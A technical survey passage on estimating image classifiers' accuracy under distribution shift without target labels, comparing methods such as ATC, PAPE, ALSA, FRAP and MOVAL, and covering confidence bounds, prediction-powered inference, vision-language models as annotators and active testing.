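Weijian Deng and Liang Zheng proposed in 2021 to learn the relationship between images and accuracy from many artificial test sets. The developer creates these sets by altering the labelled source images, for example by blurring or rotating them. The labels stay valid, so the developer can measure the model's accuracy on each set. For each set the developer also computes a number that needs no labels, such as the distance between the set's features and those of the training images, and fits a regression line that predicts accuracy from this number. The developer then computes the same number for the real target images and uses the line to estimate the model's accuracy on them. This works only if the number and accuracy are related in the same way under the real shift as under the artificial ones.

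Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tried to improve the regression's input by combining confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions are spread across classes. Confidence alone can be high even when a model puts every image in the same class. Let P be a table of the model's probabilities, with a row for each of n images and a column for each of k classes. Their measure is the nuclear norm of P, the sum of its singular values, divided by √(min(n, k) × n). With ten classes and many images, it is 1 for certain predictions spread evenly over the classes, 0.32 for certain predictions of a single class, and 0.1 for predictions that give every class equal probability.

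The nuclear norm explained an average of 98.4% of the variation in accuracy across four groups of artificially altered test sets, compared with 89.1% for ATC and 86.3% for average confidence. If the accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical errors would be about 2.5, 6.6 and 7.4 points. For natural shifts, Deng and colleagues plot the results against lines fitted to the artificial sets. The natural sets lay close to the line for the nuclear norm, but sketches and ObjectNet lay away from it for ATC and difference of confidences. The paper does not report these errors in points.

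An even spread of predictions suggests high accuracy only if the classes are about equally common. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one, an imbalance that would be normal in camera-trap data.

### PAPE

A model calibrated on the source data can be miscalibrated on the target data. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) presents Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which uses importance weights to calibrate the model for the target. PAPE is designed for binary classifiers.

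1. Train a domain classifier on source and target inputs and convert its outputs into importance weights.
2. Fit a calibration function c to the labelled source data, counting each example by its weight. For a model score f(x), the function returns the weighted share of source examples with that score that are positive.
3. For each target example, take c(f(x)) as the probability that the model is right if it predicted positive, and 1 − c(f(x)) if it predicted negative. The average is the estimated accuracy.

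Suppose the sign classifier gave every image the same confidence, by day and by night. Ordinary calibration would set that confidence to 93%, its accuracy on the test set. Calibration with weights of 0.67 for daylight images and 4 for night images would set it to 87%, the target accuracy. If the model already gave night images a lower confidence that matched its accuracy on them, the weights would change nothing.

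Białek and colleagues prove that the accuracy estimate is off by at most the model's average calibration error on the target. Measuring that error requires target labels, so PAPE relies on covariate shift and good weights to keep it small. In their tests on 959 combinations of dataset and model from US census tables, PAPE gave better estimates than all the other methods. This is weak evidence that PAPE works on photographs, because a domain classifier can separate two collections of images far more easily than two years of census records.

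### The comparison of 2022

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with the earlier estimators on a wide range of shifts. The table gives the average estimation error, in points, for a DenseNet-121 network after temperature scaling, with ATC using negative entropy.

| Target images | Importance weighting on confidence | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
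|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic corruptions | 10.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Entity-13, familiar kinds of object | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
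| Entity-13, unseen kinds | 22.0 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar kinds | 17.2 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen kinds | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row. The 0.8 for natural shifts is an average over only four target sets (three versions of ImageNet-v2 and a collection of sketches). Calibration greatly reduced the error of average confidence, which was 18.1 points on those four sets without it. On the synthetic ImageNet corruptions, however, calibration raised the error of this version of ATC from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

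The last four rows come from BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet's classes into broader ones. A class might contain brown bears in the source and polar bears in the target. The "familiar" and "unseen" rows both include natural shifts and many synthetic corruptions, so the difference between them shows the effect of the unseen kinds. Across the four BREEDS datasets, ATC's error on unseen kinds ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and importance weighting's ranged from 22 to 31.5.

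### Why unseen kinds of object defeat these methods

Suppose the model mistakes many polar bears for white dogs and is as confident about them as about real dogs. The test set has no polar bears, so it can't show how often the model is right about them at that confidence. Average confidence, ATC and importance weighting all count these images as if they were ordinary dogs. A second copy of the model trained on the same photographs may make the same mistake, in which case the two copies agree. PAPE cannot help either, because no source image can represent the polar bears, however large its weight.

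Regression does not solve the problem if the artificial test sets contain only familiar kinds. On one BREEDS dataset, Living-17, Garg and colleagues fitted a line for difference of confidences on labelled target sets with familiar kinds of animal, then applied it to sets with unseen kinds. The line reduced the average estimation error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC without regression had an error of 10.2.

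### ALSA

Softmax discards some information, since adding the same amount to all of a model's scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, work with the raw scores, known as logits. Their method places a set of reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the source images. Each anchor has a position a, a strength p that can be positive or negative, and a number v that controls how quickly its influence fades. The estimated probability that the model is right on an image with logits z is

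sigmoid( Σ p × exp(−v² × distance(z, a)²) ),

where the sum runs over the anchors and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the anchors so that this formula predicts which source images the model gets right. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the target images.

The formula allows a different relationship between confidence and accuracy for each class, but it assumes that accuracy in each region of logit space is the same in source and target. It assigns images far from every anchor the accuracy of a random guess. This is cautious for unfamiliar images, but it does not help when an image of a polar bear produces logits similar to a dog's.

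The table shows average errors in percentage points. Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) estimates the model's error from how far its predicted probabilities on the target data must move to become definite labels with the source's class frequencies. It therefore assumes that the target data has the same class frequencies as the source.

| Target images | Type of shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA |
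|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Natural | 4.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Natural | 8.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet-v2 | Natural | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Office-31 | Natural | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Synthetic | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | Synthetic | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| MNIST-M, digits | Synthetic | 13.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

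ALSA was less accurate than ATC on three of the seven datasets, including ImageNet-v2. But it had no very large errors, whereas ATC was off by more than 41 points on Office-31.

### Help from a foundation model

All of these methods fail when the model is confidently wrong in a new way. A second model trained on much broader data might not make the same mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues use CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, as this second model in their method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), published in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (June 2026).

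1. Run the model under test and CLIP on the target images.
2. Rescale CLIP's scores with one temperature for the whole target set, so that its probabilities are as close as possible to those of the model under test. Without this step CLIP's probabilities are nearly equal for all classes.
3. For each image, average the two lists of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Multiply the tested model's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products. This is the image's score.
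5. Choose a threshold on the source scores as in ATC, and report the share of target images below it as the estimated error.

Suppose the model under test gives a polar bear a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a bear, and CLIP gives the reverse. The averaged probabilities are 50% each, and the score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If CLIP had also given dog a 90% chance, the score would have been 0.82. Disagreement moves the image towards the error side of the threshold, but this helps only where CLIP recognises an object that the tested model does not.

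Over 18 groups of target sets, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP. The next best method, thresholded COT, averaged 6.7, and both versions of ATC averaged about 8.5. FRAP's narrow lead with CLIP depends on four groups based on the CIFAR datasets, where it averaged 5.2 points and thresholded COT averaged 12.0. On the other 14 groups, thresholded COT was better, at 5.2 points compared with 6.9. On natural ImageNet shifts, FRAP's error was 2.2 points with CLIP and 1.2 with SigLIP, compared with 1.5 for ATC. On synthetic ImageNet corruptions, FRAP's error with CLIP was 4.8 points, compared with 2.1 for thresholded COT.

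Shuxuan Li and colleagues also replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, and the average error was still only 8.1 points. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore comes from the tested model's own outputs and the threshold. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an error of 10.3 points, so the foundation model was not a good substitute for labels.

### MOVAL and medical images

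Zeju Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for medical images from a new scanner or hospital. It calibrates each predicted class separately. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single temperature cannot correct both.

For example, suppose a skin lesion classifier predicts "mole" for 90% of the test images, with 97% confidence and 95% accuracy. It predicts "melanoma" for the other 10%, with 62% confidence and 80% accuracy. Average confidence and accuracy are both 93.5%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If it predicts "melanoma" for half of a clinic's images, and the confidence and accuracy of each prediction stay the same, its accuracy there is 87.5%, but its average confidence is 79.5%. Calibrating the two predictions separately gives the correct estimate of 87.5%.

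MOVAL also averages several estimators that use different measures of confidence. It can estimate other metrics besides accuracy, by using calibrated probabilities in place of labels. In segmentation, where a network marks the pixels that belong to a lesion, the estimated F1 score is

2 × (sum of lesion probabilities over marked pixels) / (number of marked pixels + sum of lesion probabilities over all pixels).

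The tests cover six tasks and 6,572 settings. The table shows the average error, in points, when estimating accuracy on the first three tasks and F1 on the rest. Average confidence is uncalibrated here, and ATC uses confidence with one threshold for all classes.

| Task | Shifts | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced training set | 95 synthetic | 32.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
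| CIFAR-100, unbalanced training set | 95 synthetic | 46.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions | 7 natural | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Heart MRI | 65 synthetic | 17.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Heart MRI | 4 natural | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate MRI | 83 synthetic | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Prostate MRI | 5 natural | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, MRI | 83 synthetic | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, MRI | 12 natural | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

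MOVAL improved on ATC in every row, and on skin, heart and prostate images it did well on natural shifts too. But its error for brain lesions was 2.1 points on artificially altered scans and 25.5 points on scans from 12 other scanners. One possible cause, based on the F1 formula, is that the network missed some lesions with complete confidence. Suppose it marks 100 pixels, each with a lesion probability of 80%, and gives all other pixels a probability of zero. The estimated F1 is 160/180, or 89%. If the scan also contains a second lesion of 100 pixels that the network missed, the true F1 is 160/280, or 57%, but the estimate is still 89% because those pixels have a probability of zero.

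MOVAL's error also varied by metric, which the averages don't show. For the three classification tasks, it was 3.1 points for accuracy but 14.8 for F1 and 24.1 for precision, the share of positive answers that are right. Class-by-class calibration reduced the estimates' sensitivity to label shift but did not eliminate it. When the CIFAR-10 target contained only the two rarest training classes, calibrating this way reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. The team also chose a different combination of estimators for each task and metric. This may make the results look better than they would be in practice, since a developer with a new task would have no target labels to guide that choice.

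### Whether success on benchmarks justifies trust on a new shift

No estimator can work for every shift, so trust in any of these methods has to be based on its past results. The best reason for trust is that real shifts are not designed to defeat an estimator. Blur, noise and poor light, for example, often reduce a model's accuracy and confidence together. Three research groups have also found that ATC works well on natural ImageNet shifts, with errors of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.5 points. Models typically lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-v2, so ATC would have been a much better guide than the original test score.

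However, a collection of benchmark shifts has the same weakness as a biased test set. Researchers gather shifts that are easy to generate or already have labels, so the shift at a new hospital is not a random draw from the collection. Only 28 of the 449 shifts in the MOVAL table are natural. The 95 ImageNet corruptions are 19 types at five strengths each, so they amount to far fewer than 95 independent tests. A hospital that checked MOVAL on altered versions of its own brain scans would expect the estimate to be off by about two points, but it could be off by 25.

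The accuracy of these estimates also varies with the model being tested. On shifted images of digits, Garg and colleagues found an error of 14.6 points for difference of confidences and 3.5 for ATC. The comparison in the FRAP paper, which used a different network, found 2.0 points for difference of confidences and 13.8 for ATC. For natural shifts of CIFAR-10, ATC's error was 2.9 points in Garg and colleagues' study and 12.7 in the FRAP paper. The FRAP comparison included models saved at various stages of training, which may explain part of the difference, but a developer's own model could resemble those in either study.

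Even when the task is only to rank models by accuracy, a method that works well in one setting may work poorly in another. When Deng and colleagues used ATC to rank large collections of models, the rank correlation with the true order (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) was 0.99 on ImageNet-v2 but 0.11 on microscope images of tissue that might contain tumours. The correlations for the nuclear norm were 0.94 and 0.77, respectively.

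A method's good record is therefore reasonable evidence that it will work on a kind of shift already tested, with a similar model and the same classes and labelling rules. A slightly blurrier camera might be such a shift. The record is poor evidence when new kinds of object may appear or when different experts supply the labels. The methods also tend to overestimate accuracy, which is the more dangerous error. Average confidence without calibration consistently overstated performance in the MOVAL tests, and ATC usually did in Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison. An estimate below the accuracy a developer requires is therefore a stronger reason to hold a model back than an estimate above it is to release the model.

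## Checking the assumptions and labelling a few real-world images

A developer with no benchmark close to their own case can still test some of a method's assumptions on their own images. They can use unlabelled photographs to detect a change in the mix of images or a lack of overlap between source and target images, but not to check whether the model is equally accurate on source and target images that look the same.

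| Assumption | What unlabelled target images can show | What only target labels can show |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of images is the same | Whether the two collections differ | Whether the difference affects accuracy |
| Overlap | Whether some target images look unlike every test image | The model's accuracy on those images |
| The weights reproduce the target mix | Whether recorded attributes match after weighting | Whether an unrecorded attribute matters |
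| Label shift | Whether any mix of classes reproduces the target's features | Whether accuracy within each class has changed |
| Stable loss | Nothing conclusive | Whether it holds |

### Testing for a shift without labels

A two-sample test checks whether two collections differ by more than chance would explain. One version reuses the domain classifier. The developer trains it on half of the source and target images and counts how often it correctly identifies which collection each remaining image came from. If the two distributions are the same and the collections are equally large, it will be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 held-out images from each side, the standard error of this accuracy is 1.1 percentage points. In the traffic sign example, a domain classifier can reach 65% accuracy from light alone, which is more than 13 standard errors above chance.

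After weighting, the developer can also pick an attribute that the weights do not use and compare its weighted share of the test set with its share of the target. If the sign classifier's developers weight on light alone, the ten rainy images in their test set of 1,000 get a weight of 4 each and make up 4% of the weighted total. Rain appears in 20% of customers' images, so the weights have not reproduced the target mix. The developers need to know which images show rain to run this check, but they don't need to label the signs.

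These checks can detect a harmless shift, such as the heavier image compression in the earlier example. With large collections, they can also detect trivial differences. Suppose a second test set has 61% daylight images and the target has 60%. With 100,000 images on each side, the difference is more than four standard errors, but it changes the sign classifier's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

A harmful shift can also go undetected. No test on images alone can distinguish a French speed limit sign from a British one that looks the same. A small sample can miss rare problems too. If 1% of target images show a new sign that the model always misreads, a sample of 200 target images has a 13% chance of containing none. A test result is therefore a good reason to look at the images, but it can't replace an error estimate.

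### Reporting a range instead of a single figure

If an assumption is in doubt, a developer can calculate how far the estimate would move if it failed. Suppose a share u of target images has no counterpart in the test set, and the model's accuracy on the rest is a. Its accuracy on the first group could be anything from 0 to 100%, so

(1 − u) × a ≤ overall accuracy ≤ (1 − u) × a + u.

With u at 10% and a at 90%, overall accuracy lies between 81% and 91%. The range is always u wide, however many test images the developer has. In the earlier example where 10% of customers' images showed snow, the range is 78.3% to 88.3%, the same two figures that the plain weighted means gave.

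The range also shows where labels would be most useful. If the developers labelled 100 snowy images and the model read 40 of them correctly, its estimated accuracy in snow would be 40%, give or take about 10 points. Snow makes up a tenth of the target, so the uncertainty it adds to the overall estimate would shrink from a range of ten points to about two.

A similar calculation applies when accuracy within a group may differ between the test images and the target. If W_k is the target share of group k, A_k is the model's accuracy on the group's test images, and its accuracy on the group in the target differs from A_k by at most δ_k, then overall target accuracy lies within Σ W_k × δ_k of the weighted estimate. For the sign classifier, allowing a difference of 2 points by day and 20 at night gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 points, or a range from 77.8% to 96.2%. This range includes the 79%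 from the example with more rain at night.

Published methods search for the worst case under a limit on the shift. Cai and colleagues list several, including one by Jeong and Namkoong that limits how much the mix of images may change. If no kind of image is more than B times as common in the target as in the source, the worst possible target consists of the 1/B of the source on which the model does worst. With B = 4 and images grouped by light, that is a quarter of the sign test set, made up of all the night images (10% of the set) and some of the daylight images (15% of the set). The error is (0.10 × 25% + 0.15 × 5%) / 0.25 = 13%, the same as in the actual target. With B = 10, the worst target contains only night images and the error is 25%.

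Sahoo and colleagues, also on that list, keep the mix of images fixed and let the probability of each label for a given image change by a limited factor, as it might if a hidden attribute became more common. If wrong answers within each light group could become between half and twice as common, the sign classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 93.5%.

Unlabelled images offer no evidence for a particular δ or factor, so it is often more useful to work backwards from the decision. If a customer requires 80% accuracy and the weighted estimate is 87%, the model would miss the requirement if its real-world accuracy at night were below 57.5%, more than 17.5 points lower than its night accuracy on the test set. In the rain example, accuracy at night was 55%, so developers who had seen the model struggle with rainy signs would have good reason to doubt that it met the requirement.

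### Finding the cause of a drop with labelled target images

A developer with some labelled target images can separate a change in the mix of images from a change in labels given the images. Cai and colleagues do this by comparing accuracy on a shared distribution, in which an image is common only if it is common in both source and target. If s(x) and t(x) are the source and target densities, the shared density is proportional to s(x)t(x) / (s(x) + t(x)).

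1. Train a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target images to output d(x), the probability that an image came from the target.
2. Weight each labelled source image by d(x) and each labelled target image by 1 − d(x). Both weighted sets now have the shared mix of images.
3. Calculate four accuracies: on the source, on the weighted source, on the weighted target and on the target.
4. Subtract each from the one before.

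The first difference is the effect of moving from the source mix to the shared mix. The second compares source and target images with the same mix, so only a change in the model's accuracy on similar images can cause it. The third is the effect of moving from the shared mix to the target mix, which includes images that were rare or missing in the source. The comparison also works on a summary z in place of the whole image. If z is the class, the second difference tests the label shift assumption.

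The table shows two versions of the sign example, with light as z, and one of the experiments by Cai and colleagues. In that experiment, two models classified land and building use from satellite images, with source images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. One model had ordinary training and the other used DANN, the adversarial adaptation method. For each model, z was the features it extracted. Figures are rounded.

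| | Source mix to shared mix | Accuracy on similar images | Shared mix to target mix | Total drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, only the light mix changes | 1.6 | 0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Signs, more rain at night as well | 1.6 | 3.6 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

For the ordinary satellite model, a change in the mix of images explains the whole drop in accuracy, so importance weights on its features would have met the stable-loss condition, at least on images common to both periods. Weights on DANN's features would not have met it. Adaptation made the features from the two periods more alike, as intended, but images with the same features now had different labels more often, so the model did hardly any better. This is a milder case, with real photographs, of the failure that Zhao and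 colleagues constructed.

The second difference is a good test of the stable-loss condition but a poor measure of the error in a weighted estimate. Extra rain makes the weighted estimate for the sign classifier eight points too high, but the second difference is only 3.6 points. Night images make up 18% of the shared mix and 40% of the target, so more than half of the error appears in the third column.

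A large second difference can also point to a missing attribute. Cai and colleagues trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict employment and deliberately left out education. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the second difference accounted for most of the drop. Adding education raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

### What a random labelled sample costs

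The simplest estimate of target accuracy needs none of these assumptions. The developer draws target images at random, has people label them, and counts how many the model got right. With n labelled images and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Labelled target images | Margin at 87% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 4,300 | 1.0 |

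Even 100 labels would usually give a better estimate than the sign classifier's raw test score, which is six points too high. But the formula assumes independent images, and images from one camera or patient tend to resemble each other. Suppose 400 images come from 20 cameras, 20 from each, and correctness has a correlation of 0.1 between images from the same camera. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the margin grows from 3.3 to 5.6 points. For this reason, *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses only one study per patient in an experiment on chest X-rays.

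Demonstrating a very low error rate takes far more labelled images. If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000, the probability of seeing no errors in n random images would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 images. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 images without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If there is one error, the developer needs about 47,000. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000 would get through the first 30,000 images without an error only 22% of the time.

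Goldman and Tsotsos point out that such thresholds are normal in engineering. The International Electrotechnical Commission's strictest safety level allows a part that operates only occasionally to fail at most once in 10,000 uses. For road vehicles, they cite a limit of one failure in 10⁸ driving hours. By the same calculation, testing against that limit requires 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. Other parts of a vehicle may catch a misread image before it causes a failure, but testing the whole system still takes the same number of hours.

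### Prediction-powered inference

For ordinary accuracy levels, label-free estimates can reduce the number of labels needed without making the result depend on the estimates' assumptions. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It uses predictions on many target images and corrects the resulting estimate with human labels for a small random sample.

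Let Z be 1 if the model under test is right about an image, according to a human label, and 0 otherwise. Let g be a cheap prediction of Z, such as the model's confidence, or 1 if a second model gives the same answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in a form that, for accuracy, becomes

estimated accuracy = λ × (mean of g over the unlabelled images) + mean of (Z − λ × g) over the labelled images,

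where λ sets how much the predictions count. If λ is fixed in advance and both sets are random samples of the target, the two terms in g cancel on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the predictions are. With L labelled and U unlabelled images, its variance is

λ² × Var(g)/U + Var(Z − λ × g)/L.

When U is large and λ has its best value, this is close to (1 − ρ²) × Var(Z)/L, where ρ is the correlation between Z and g. If the predictions are useless, ρ and the best λ are both zero, and the estimate is the ordinary average of the human labels.

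Suppose the sign developers use a vision-language model to label 100,000 customer images, and its labels match their classifier's on 92%. If they treated its labels as correct, they would report 92% accuracy with a margin of 0.2 points, but the true accuracy is 87%. They also have people label 400 random images. Among these, the classifier is wrong on 28 images where the two models' labels match and right on 8 where they differ. With λ = 1, the correction is (8 − 28)/400 = −5 points, and the estimate is 87%.

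The margin is 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the 400 human labels alone. With the best λ, about 0.67, it falls to 2.8 points, the same as the developers would get from 568 human labels alone. The correlation between agreement and correctness is 0.54, and it would have to be 0.71 to halve the number of labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning the sample size from the accuracy of the predictions.

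The best predictions identify which individual images the model gets wrong. The saving is small if the predictions only distinguish easy groups from hard ones. For example, a confidence score with one value by day and another at night would reduce the variance by 8.5%, because most of the variation in correctness is among images taken in the same light.

Other methods that combine labelled and unlabelled images can save more labelling but rely on more assumptions. Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020), in *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, added a few labelled real-world images to an old test set, resampled it to match current conditions, and predicted accuracy from the model's confidence. They reported needing 80 to 100% less labelling for the same error on Fashion-MNIST and three splits of tabular data. They created the shifts by changing the proportions of known groups, which suits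 their method. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, fit a statistical model of the true labels and the scores of several classifiers. They derive error bounds that tighten as the number of classifiers grows, but a misspecified statistical model can bias the estimates. Their method doesn't use a sample of human labels to remove that bias, as prediction-powered inference does.

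### Vision-language models as annotators

Models can label images much faster than people can. In *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026), a model scored the body condition of deer in 104,464 camera-trap images in about 40 minutes, a task that would have taken a person more than five months.

Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, tested current practice on short videos. They gave GPT-4o-mini each TikTok video's transcript and a single picture made of 16 frames, and asked which of 18 hashtags the creator had used. The model was right for 82 to 83% of videos, depending on which frames were used and how many. They then estimated how common each hashtag was, using 100 human-supplied labels to correct the model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 showed similar trends.

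Funny videos made up 5.0% of the total, but the estimate from the model's raw answers was 10.7%, and correction lowered it to 7.0%. All 18 true shares fell within the corrected 95% intervals, but correction brought only nine of the estimates closer to the truth and moved eight further away. Correcting with 100 labels adds random error, which can exceed the bias it removes when the raw estimate is already nearly right. The corrected interval was about 1.5 percentage points either side for basketball and about 4 for funny videos. The interval for funny videos is hardly narrower than 100 labels alone would give for a hashtag that common.

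These are class frequencies rather than accuracies, but weighting by class requires them. An ecologist could use the same procedure, without assuming label shift, to estimate the share of field images that contain animals.

An annotator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its answers are safe to use uncorrected. Zhu and Gligorić also had GPT-4o-mini judge characters' moods in clips from the sitcom *Friends*. Its most accurate set-up found a statistically significant association between negative moods and supporting characters, but the true association was with the main cast. Prediction-powered intervals contained the true values but were too wide to show the direction of any effect. In *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues likewise found that small errors in highly accurate image labels can cause substantial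 bias and invalid confidence intervals. They corrected for these errors with design-based supervised learning, a related method that Zhu and Gligorić report needed only a few hundred human labels.

Human labels also contain errors. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked 2,972 difficult ImageNet images, choosing among anonymous suggestions from earlier human labels and two models. On about half, they accepted GPT-4o's label as the only correct one or added it to the existing label. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the 2,972 images rose from 34% to 55%, though its answers did not change. Errors are this frequent only on difficult images, but prediction-powered inference corrects towards whatever labels people supply. If 2% of those labels are wrong, the accuracy estimate can be off by up to two percentage points at any sample size.

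### Active testing

Random sampling uses many labels on images that the model almost certainly gets right. Active testing labels more of the images where an error is likely, then weights the results to correct for the unequal selection. If the pool of target images is much larger than the number of labels, each labelled image gets a weight of about 1/(N × q), where N is the size of the pool and q is the probability of choosing that image. This is also importance weighting, but the developer knows the weights exactly because they set the selection probabilities.

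For the sign classifier, the best split of 400 labels between day and night puts 57% of them on night images, although these make up 40% of the target. This split reduces the margin of error from 3.3 points with random sampling to 3.0. If the developers guessed wrongly about where the errors are and put 90% of their labels on daylight images, the margin would be 5.5 points, which is worse than with random sampling.

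*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) used 500 labels to estimate the average cross-entropy loss, the many-class form of logistic loss, of image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Standard active testing did worse than random sampling on both datasets, probably because the model that chose the images predicted their losses badly. The paper's method adds a correction based on labels from CLIP, as in prediction-powered inference, and chooses images where the loss is likely to differ most from the loss implied by CLIP's labels. It had a lower median error than random sampling on both datasets, except in one Tiny-ImageNet setting, where it did about equally well.

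A simpler design provides part of the benefit of active testing. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) compares active selection with a stratified sample, which groups items by an automatic score and labels items from each group in proportion to the group's size. The paper's conclusion about active selection changed when the stratified sample replaced uniform sampling as the baseline. The paper also counts the labels that an active method uses to learn where to sample. The sign example shows how the gains divide between stratification and active selection.

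| How the developers use 400 labels | Margin (points) | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3.30 | 400 |
| Light groups in proportion to size | 3.15 | 437 |
| Light groups, with extra labels at night | 2.98 | 490 |
| Random sample, corrected predictions, λ = 1 | 2.90 | 517 |
| Random sample, corrected predictions, best λ | 2.77 | 568 |

Using the model's uncertainty to choose which images to label is risky when its errors are rare and made with high confidence. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, estimated the share of fraudulent transactions among 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their starting model gave 39 of the fraudulent payments a fraud probability below 1%. With labels for 2.5% of the payments, the nominal 95% intervals from three active methods contained the true share in 63 to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for both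 random sampling and prediction-powered inference. A run that misses the confident mistakes underestimates the share and gives too narrow an interval. The data were tabular, but an image classifier that confidently labels polar bears as dogs would create the same problem.

### When nobody can draw a random target sample

Before a system's first deployment, the only target images come from a pilot project, which might run the model on a few customers' cameras without acting on its predictions. These images represent the pilot customers, who may drive on better roads or live in a drier region than later customers. The developer still has to report a range of possible accuracies for conditions the pilot did not include.

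Random samples also become outdated. Goldman and Tsotsos accept a year of X-rays from one hospital as a random sample only by assuming that X-rays there change little from year to year. A new scanner would break that assumption, and the hospital would have to label a fresh sample.

Rare conditions are a problem even when target images are plentiful. If one image in 10,000 shows a sign covered in snow, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The developers would have to search for such images, or stage them, and then weight the results by how rarely such images occur. This is valid only if the images they find are typical of the ones they miss. A detector can help with the search, as in *DISCount* (2023), which uses a detector's output to decide which images people check when counting objects in large collections. A search guided this way will tend to miss objects that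 the detector fails to recognise.

In medicine, images may be available without labels. A clinic can sample lesion photographs at random, but it cannot justify a biopsy for every harmless-looking mole. If 30% of the sampled lesions never receive a diagnosis and the model is right on 90% of the others, its accuracy on the whole sample could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. Following the undiagnosed patients for a year or two would narrow the range but delay the estimate.
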